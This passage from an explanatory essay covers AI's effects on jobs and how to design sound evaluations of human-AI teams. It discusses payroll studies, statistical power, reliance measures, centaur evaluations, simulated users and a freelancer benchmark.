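Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used the Economic Index to separate occupations in which people mostly use Claude to automate tasks from those in which they mostly use it to complement their own work. Employment of young workers fell in the first group, while employment in the second was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. The labels are crude, but this is the best evidence that the distinction between automating and complementing work is related to employment. It doesn't show that making a tool more collaborative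 would save jobs, because the occupations differ in other ways. For example, jobs that depend on experience may be harder to automate and also have stronger demand for staff.

They have since stopped calling the second kind of use "augmentative". In growth economics, a labour-augmenting technology multiplies the effective work each person does. The translators' tool would count as labour-augmenting even if half the translators lost their jobs.

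The researchers present these findings as descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, it shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Fortune (2026) reports that critics have blamed interest rates, overhiring by technology companies, remote work and a generally weak hiring market. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the researchers exclude technology firms. Other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of exposed young workers in the US and Britain, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute.

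In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a national survey and found that unemployment among recent American graduates did not rise significantly in the summer of 2026, compared with either older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they also counted people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one.

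Both findings can be true. A graduate who fails to become a programmer and takes a less exposed job adds to the gap in the payroll records but isn't unemployed. That would be a milder harm than unemployment, though it could still be serious if the graduate earns or learns less in the second job. The studies also cover different groups, and a survey might miss a fairly small effect.

Anthropic's interviews fit the payroll pattern. Neely reports that two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company eliminated the position. Most of the reduction came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. One cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after an agent took over checks against its approval rules. Anthropic interviewed its own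 customers, so the sample isn't representative, but these cases help explain how jobs can disappear without many layoffs.

### Task, job and society

A hospital choosing between a radiologist with AI and an AI alone for a single *task* should mostly compare their results and costs. If the AI alone is clearly better, and the hospital accepts responsibility for the AI's errors and keeps people who can audit it, replacement is usually the better choice. Keeping the radiologist in the task would leave patients worse off for the sake of a benefit she may never receive.

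The effect on her *job* is a separate question. She might use the freed time for difficult cases and talking to patients, and cheaper scans might lead doctors to order many more of them. Or the hospital might not hire a successor when she retires. A job can become more valuable when AI replaces people in one of its tasks, and the number of jobs can fall even if AI augments people in every task. The result depends on demand and on what other work needs doing.

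Many sensible decisions about single tasks could together cause the society-wide loss of bargaining power that Brynjolfsson fears. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* models the US economy in 2030. In its scenarios with up to about twice normal growth, unemployment stays within its historical range and wages hold steady or rise. With growth faster than any in history, knowledge workers' wages and job prospects worsen, although society as a whole is far richer. Whether people accept that outcome will depend largely on how the gains are shared.

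A hospital can't do much about this by having radiologists keep reading scans that AI reads better than they do. Governments can tax the gains, subsidise training for beginners, and fund research into AI that makes new kinds of work possible, and researchers can build benchmarks that reward such AI. So Brynjolfsson could be right about which AI the world should invest in, even if the hospital is right to let AI read its scans alone.

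## How should a human-AI team be evaluated?

Anyone choosing between a person, an AI and a team of both has to test all three, because the person's and the AI's separate scores are poor predictors of the team's score. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of a patient's symptoms. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some chatted with one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

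Working alone from the full description, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. Compared with people who had no model, they were about as good at choosing the level of care and worse at naming conditions.

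The transcripts show that people often left out facts the models needed and then failed to pick out the good suggestions. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only some of the necessary facts. Such omissions partly explain why the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. The models offered about two conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant, compared with 39% of the conditions in people's final answers. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

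The scoring may explain some of the gap in naming conditions. An answer counted as correct if any listed condition was relevant, which favours long lists, and people listed only 1.33 conditions on average. But the question about the level of care had a single right answer, and people with GPT-4o or Command R+ did clearly worse than the model alone on that question too.

Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on a topic where its users scored below 20%, so a medical exam would not have revealed how poorly people did when using the models.

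An AI may also give different answers once a person is involved. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 21 versions of language models 61 published hospital cases, with and without a clinician's reasoning. When that reasoning left out the correct diagnosis, the models were on average 5.4 percentage points less likely to include it themselves. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, while one version of Gemini 3 Pro was unaffected. Expert reasoning made the models on average 20.4 points more likely to include the correct diagnosis, but some of that gain came from copying the expert's list, which contained it.

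### Designing the comparison

A sound study uses cases that resemble the real work and have correct answers that experts settled in advance. The human alone, the AI alone and the team should work on the same cases. Researchers can randomly assign people to work with or without the AI, or have each person do some cases with it and some without, in a random order. If people see the same case twice, they need a long gap to forget it, such as the eight weeks between readings in the study of children's X-rays.

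The AI-alone baseline should be as good as an organisation could reasonably make it, since a careless prompt makes the team look better by comparison. A prompt that someone writes once and reuses for every case is part of the AI system. If someone has to rewrite it for each case, that is human labour, and the result should count as the team's. The AI should also get only information that it would have in practice. In Bean and colleagues' study, doctors wrote the descriptions that the models received, and a patient at home wouldn't have one. The models' solo scores therefore show what they could do with a good account of the symptoms, and a health service couldn't get that performance just by removing the patient from the conversation.

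People alone, the AI alone, and the team should all get the same amount of time and computing power. If people get ten minutes alone but twenty with the AI, the extra time might explain any improvement. If the team can ask the AI to revise its work five times, the AI alone should also get five attempts. Where equal amounts would be unrealistic, researchers can report how much time and computing power each condition used.

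The participants should be like the people who will use the system. Bean and colleagues matched each group to the UK population, which suits a chatbot for the public but would be wrong for a tool aimed at radiologists. Participants also need practice, or the study will measure their first encounter with the tool. Whether to tell them the correct answer after each case depends on the job. Feedback may help people use explanations well, as the reanalysis of earlier experiments suggested, so a study that provides feedback could overstate how well a team would do in a job without it. Researchers should report results for early and late cases separately to show whether people are still learning.

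An evaluation should measure time, reliance, confidence and skill as well as accuracy. The time recorded should include checking and correcting the AI's work. To measure reliance, researchers need to know how often people accept the AI's answer when only the AI is right, and how often they keep their own when only they are right. Researchers can also ask people how sure they are, to see whether their confidence matches their accuracy. To detect any loss of skill, researchers can test people without the AI before the study and again some weeks later, and compare them with a group that did the same work without AI.

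Rare severe errors are the hardest to measure. If a team makes none in 300 cases, its true rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a severe error. Researchers can include more cases of the dangerous kind, but they then have to adjust for this when they estimate overall accuracy.

### Choosing the baseline after seeing the scores

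Testing for complementarity by comparing the team with whichever member scored higher alone biases the comparison against the team. Suppose a person and an AI would each get 80% right in the long run, and a study tests each on 400 cases. Each measured score will typically be off by about 2 percentage points, so one member will usually score higher by luck, and the higher score will average about 81.1%. A team whose true accuracy is 81% is better than both members, but on average it will score slightly below the higher of their two measured scores.

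The shortcut can also make a team look better than the evidence justifies. Suppose the AI alone scores 80% and the team scores 83%, each with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 1 point. Only a few people did the task without AI, and they scored 78% with a standard error of 4 points. The team's 3-point lead over the AI has a standard error of about 1.4, so it is statistically significant. Its 5-point lead over the people has a standard error of about 4.1, so people alone might be just as good as the team. A researcher who compared the team only with the AI, because the AI appeared stronger than the people, would miss this.

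The remedy is to compare the team with each member separately, and to call it complementary only if it is clearly better than both. Running two tests doesn't require a stricter threshold, because the team has to pass both. Having to pass both does make success harder to demonstrate. If the members are equally good and the team has an 80% chance of passing each test, it has only about a 69% chance of passing both.

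### How many judgments are enough

Small gains need large studies. For a comparison between two separate groups, with the usual 5% threshold for significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of independent judgments needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies. To tell a team that is 83% accurate from an AI that is 80% accurate, this gives

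7.85 × (0.1411 + 0.16) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 2,600

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

One person's judgments aren't independent, because a careless reader will be careless on many cases. To allow for this, researchers multiply the required number of judgments by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of judgments per person and *r* is the correlation between them. If each person judges 20 cases and the correlation is only 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, so each group needs about 5,100 judgments from 256 people, instead of 2,600 from about 130.

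Comparing each person's answers before and after they see the AI's advice can reduce the sample size needed, because the person and the case stay the same. Suppose advice corrects 8 wrong answers in every 100 and spoils 5 right ones, a net gain of 3 percentage points. Detecting that gain takes about 1,130 independent pairs of answers. This design measures uplift, or how much the AI improves people's answers, so comparing the team with the AI alone requires a separate sample-size calculation.

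The cases in a study are also a sample. If 100 people each read the same 50 X-rays, the study has 5,000 judgments but only 50 X-rays, and the AI may happen to do unusually well on those 50. Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which human-AI teams outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone at classifying reviews and answering law-school admission questions. When they treated the reviews and questions as samples of those the researchers could have used, this advantage held up for the reviews but not for the law-school questions.

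### How well could the team have done?

A team's score can be disappointing because the person and the AI could add little to each other's work, or because they could add a lot but the person made poor use of it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these explanations by calculating what an ideal decision-maker could have achieved with the same information.

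In the earlier example, the doctor reads 70 of 100 X-rays correctly, the AI reads 80 correctly, and they disagree on 30. Suppose 20 of the disagreements are about wrists, where the AI is right 18 times, and 10 are about ankles, where the doctor is right 8 times.

| How the team settles its 30 disagreements | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 80 |
| Follows the AI on wrists and the doctor on ankles | 86 |
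| Follows the AI on 15 of the wrists and the doctor on everything else | 82 |
| What the team actually does, following the AI 15 times | 79 |

The first row is what Guo and colleagues call the *rational baseline*, the score from always following whichever member is better overall. The second is the *rational benchmark*, the best score available to someone who knows each member's record and can see which kind of X-ray it is. (The ceiling of 90 is out of reach without knowing the answers in advance.)

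The team falls 7 correct answers short of the benchmark. It followed the AI 15 times when it should have followed it 20 times, and the third row shows that this alone accounts for 4 of the 7. Guo and colleagues call this *reliance loss*. The other 3 are *discrimination loss*, which comes from following the AI on the wrong cases. Telling the doctor how accurate the AI is might reduce the reliance loss. To reduce the discrimination loss, she has to learn that the AI is good at wrists and bad at ankles.

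The method gives different diagnoses for different real experiments. In a study of fake hotel reviews, people knew little that the AI didn't, so the benchmark was barely above the baseline. Because even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing, Guo and colleagues consider the experiment poorly suited to studying complementarity. On the law-school questions, teams beat the baseline but stayed far below the benchmark. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations led people to over-rely on the AI. People did follow it somewhat too often, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

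The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is a unique text or image. In their main estimates, Guo and colleagues assume that the ideal decision-maker knows the record for each case in the data, which makes the benchmark too high. They found the same pattern when they grouped similar cases, which gives a more cautious estimate.

A later paper, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), measures how much each member could add to the other's decisions. In the X-ray example, the AI's readings could add 16 correct answers to the doctor's 70, and the doctor's could add 6 to the AI's 80. In an online experiment, people improved more with an AI that had more to add by this measure. Before running a full study, a company choosing between two models could therefore calculate which one has more to add to its staff's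 existing decisions.

### Did participants know enough to do better?

Calling people biased or over-reliant implies that they could have done better with the information they had. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, reviewed 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions. Of the 39 that found fault with people's decisions, only 10 gave participants enough information to work out the best decision, even in principle.

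One of their examples is an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book a flight that may be delayed. They see details of the flight, an AI's prediction and a confidence score. They know that the AI is right 80% of the time, but not how often flights are delayed, or whether the confidence score applies to this particular prediction. Even a perfectly rational participant couldn't calculate from this when to follow the AI. So if people who also got explanations followed wrong predictions more often, that wouldn't show that explanations cause over-reliance.

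Hullman and colleagues want researchers to tell participants how the study will score them, and to use the same scoring in the analysis. If a missed delay is scored as twice as bad as a false alarm, people should sometimes act on an unlikely delay, and an analysis that only counts correct answers would penalize them for it. Participants also need to know how common each outcome is, perhaps from worked examples. Researchers should judge a decision by what the person could have known. Someone who takes an umbrella because of a reliable forecast of rain has not made a mistake if the day stays dry.

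If participants have this information and still do badly, researchers can look for the cause. Participants may have started with the wrong idea of how common each outcome is, misread the display, given the new evidence the wrong weight, or chosen badly despite correct beliefs.

Real users often lack this information too. A hospital that wants to know how well its doctors will work with a new tool should test them with what they will be told in practice, even if that leaves the problem underspecified. The hospital can use such a study to predict the team's results, but not to conclude that the doctors are irrational.

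### Skill at working with AI

Two studies of the same AI can reach different results because one recruited people who were better at using it. Riedl and Weidmann estimate this skill separately from the ability to solve problems alone. They use *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that can compare people who have answered different questions. In its simplest form,

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

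Working alone, a person with an ability of 0 has a 27% chance of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of 1. Riedl and Weidmann give each person a second ability for working with AI. If that ability is 1.5, the person has a 62% chance of correctly answering the same question with the AI's help.

A statistical model that gave each person separate abilities for working alone and working with AI predicted their answers better than a model with a single ability for both. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34 across all participants, and 0.64 among those who had answered more questions alone, whose solo ability was easier to estimate. People who do well alone tend to do well with AI, but there are many exceptions. The gap between the best and worst performers shrank by about 59% when they worked with AI.

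The method also shows a smaller gap between the AI models. GPT-4o scored 32 percentage points more than Llama-3.1-8B when each worked alone, but only about six more when each worked with people. A buyer who compared only the solo scores would have greatly overestimated how much the choice of model affected these users' results.

Most participants answered only three questions alone, which is too few to rank individuals, and Riedl and Weidmann don't try to. An employer would need a much longer test for hiring. To evaluate a team, it may be enough to know whether the participants as a group are as skilled with AI as the people who will do the work.

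### Counting the person's minutes

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position*, propose *centaur evaluations*, in which people and AI solve tasks jointly. They argue that current benchmarks mostly test AI by itself, and so encourage developers to build systems that replace people. A centaur evaluation specifies who the people are, what they and the AI can see and do, and how to score the result. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* summarises the result as

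*Y* = *f*(*K*, *L*)

where *Y* is the team's performance, *K* is the amount of computing the AI may use and *L* is the minutes of human time. The human alone is *f*(0, *L*) and the AI alone is *f*(*K*, 0). Economists describe a factory's output in the same way, with capital and labour as the inputs.

This lets evaluators ask how much one more minute of a person's time adds to the quality of the team's work. Suppose an AI writes market reports, an editor improves them, and clients score the results out of 100.

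| Editor's minutes | Score | Points gained per extra minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | – |
| 10 | 78 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 82 | 0.4 |
| 30 | 83 | 0.1 |

Suppose each point is worth $2 to the company and the editor costs $1 a minute. Each of her first ten minutes earns $1.60, so they are worth paying for. Each of the next ten earns only 80 cents, so the company should stop at ten. It can compare this with spending more on the AI. If doubling the computing costs $2 and raises the score from 78 to 80, the company gains $4 for $2 and should do it.

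Now suppose a new model scores 85 alone and 87 with ten minutes of editing. The editor still improves the reports, but each minute of her editing adds only 40 cents of value. If she would score less than 87 working alone, the team is complementary, yet the company would do better without her. A study that tested a single time limit and ignored cost would not show this.

Estimating the whole curve is expensive because each time limit needs its own large sample. When the Stanford Digital Economy Lab published its description of centaur evaluations, it was still preparing its own. The lab suggests recruiting people online, comparing versions of a tool in real workplaces, or running competitions for human-AI teams.

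### A test for software teams

*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case but still includes testing AI alone, as the first of three tiers. In that tier, quick tests screen for basic ability. Next, tests with simulated people help developers improve the design. Tests with real people come last, for systems close to release or fields where nobody has yet measured how teams perform.

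A proposed first benchmark would use real problems from open-source software projects and compare four arms: a programmer alone, an AI alone, a programmer and an AI working at the same time, and a programmer and an AI taking turns. Researchers would count the problems solved, measure the time taken, and check the quality of the code. They would also record how often programmers accepted or overrode the AI's suggestions and whether they were right to. Programmers would take a test without AI before and after the experiment, to show whether working with AI had made them better or worse.

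This design covers most of what a sound study needs, including both baselines, and its two team arms would show whether the arrangement matters. Kulveit and colleagues only outline the study and have not run it. The programmers' skill at using AI could distort the results, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that learning to measure this skill should come early.

The obvious objection is that recruiting people and getting ethical approval take far longer than running a model on a fixed set of questions. Kulveit and colleagues reply that researchers could share platforms and recruit participants through specialised companies, as clinical trials do. They also point to LMArena, a popular ranking of AI models based on the public's votes. That is a weak precedent, because a programming problem may take an afternoon, far longer than a vote. Their better reply is that only a few systems need the third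 tier.

People also vary in skill and motivation, which makes results noisy and hard to reproduce. Kulveit and colleagues recommend standard procedures, larger samples and having the same people work in several conditions. They add that variation can be useful, since a good AI partner should be able to adapt to different people. Even with these measures, another laboratory can't reproduce a study exactly, because it can't recruit the same people in the same state of knowledge, but it can repeat the study if the original laboratory publishes its materials and logs.

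A benchmark of teams might also fail to encourage the kind of AI its supporters want. If developers compete on the team's score, the winner could be an AI that does all the work without the person's help. Ranking systems by how much the person adds would avoid that, but a developer could then improve its rank by making the AI perform worse alone. Publishing the scores of the person alone, the AI alone and the team would at least make both strategies visible.

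### Simulated users

Simulated people are cheap to test with and don't tire, but the results can be misleading. Bean and colleagues repeated their medical study with GPT-4o playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, much better than real people using the same models. Their choices also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one.

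A simulation could still be useful if it ranked the scenarios in the right order of difficulty, but the simulated results predicted the real ones only weakly for the level of care and not at all for naming conditions. The problem may be less severe in other tasks, but researchers should check a simulation against real people before relying on it.

Kulveit and colleagues would use simulated people mainly for early screening, because simulations probably understate real people's biases, tiredness and variety. Even tests that involve interaction are hard to compare with one another. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, by Xuan, Song and colleagues, finds that these tests differ in what they record, how they score it and what conclusions the results can support.

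### A benchmark with real workers

*CollabSkill* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents with 93 American freelancers, who completed 386 sessions on tasks from their own occupations. Two AI graders scored the resulting work, such as spreadsheets, slides and reports, out of 100. The study models each score as the sum of the agent's skill, the worker's skill and chance, which it can separate because workers used several agents. An agent gets a higher skill estimate if the same worker regularly scores higher with it than with another agent, and a worker gets a higher estimate if she scores well with every agent.

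| Agent | Rating with workers | Average score alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork | 76.7 | – |
| Claude Code | 74.8 | 77.2 |
| Codex | 71.3 | 78.0 |
| Manus | 71.2 | – |
| Gemini CLI | 69.6 | 79.4 |

The two columns use different scales, so only the order within each is meaningful. The three agents with figures in both columns rank in opposite orders. Claude Cowork, which has a graphical interface for people who don't program, ranked higher than Claude Code, although both used the same underlying model. A test of the model alone could not have detected that advantage.

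The agents' ranking is less certain than their ratings suggest. Shao and colleagues calculate a probability above 99.9% that Cowork is better than Claude Code, but when they repeatedly redrew their sample of sessions at random, Cowork came first only 71% of the time. The two graders were Claude Code and Gemini CLI, which might have favoured work from their own model families, though Gemini's last place suggests that this wasn't decisive. Shao and colleagues also assume that a worker's skill adds the same amount whichever agent she uses.

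The study's AI-alone baseline is demanding because an AI researcher wrote the agent's instructions. Workers in the top quarter for skill with AI beat the agent alone in 74% of comparisons, while those in the bottom quarter did so in 27%. This large difference is partly circular, because the ratings that put workers in the top quarter came from the same sessions, and some of those workers were just lucky. A fair test would rate workers on one set of tasks and compare them with the AI on another. The study also had no human-alone condition, so it can't show uplift or complementarity.

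### When the model changes

Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026, and the three models they tested are now out of date. They expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but thought it unclear whether users would benefit. A model that asked better questions might well get more of the necessary facts from people, so the 34.5% is not a reliable measure of today's chatbots. Shao and colleagues likewise date their ranking to early 2026.

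Changing a model's settings can also change its results. In the study by Lopez and colleagues, misleading notes lowered GPT-5's chance of including the correct diagnosis by 10.4 percentage points with its extra reasoning switched off, but by only 1.7 to 4.4 points at higher reasoning settings. Researchers should therefore report the model's name, exact version, settings and instructions.

Judgments that people made before seeing the AI's answer can be reused when the model is replaced, because they don't depend on which AI was used. A hospital can run a new model on the same cases and count how often only the doctor is right, only the model is right, or both are wrong. Within a day, it would know the most the team could gain by choosing between the two answers, and how selective doctors would have to be when overruling the model. If the new model is already right on nearly every case the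 doctors get right, a larger study may not be worth running.

The doctors' final decisions do depend on the model, so the hospital has to collect those again after each update. It could run a small study permanently instead of starting a large one each time, randomly assigning cases to the old or new version. Comparing the two over the same weeks would prevent a change in the doctors or their patients from being mistaken for an effect of the update. The hospital should measure the team both immediately and after some practice, because an update can make a team worse at first, as in the Marvin game.
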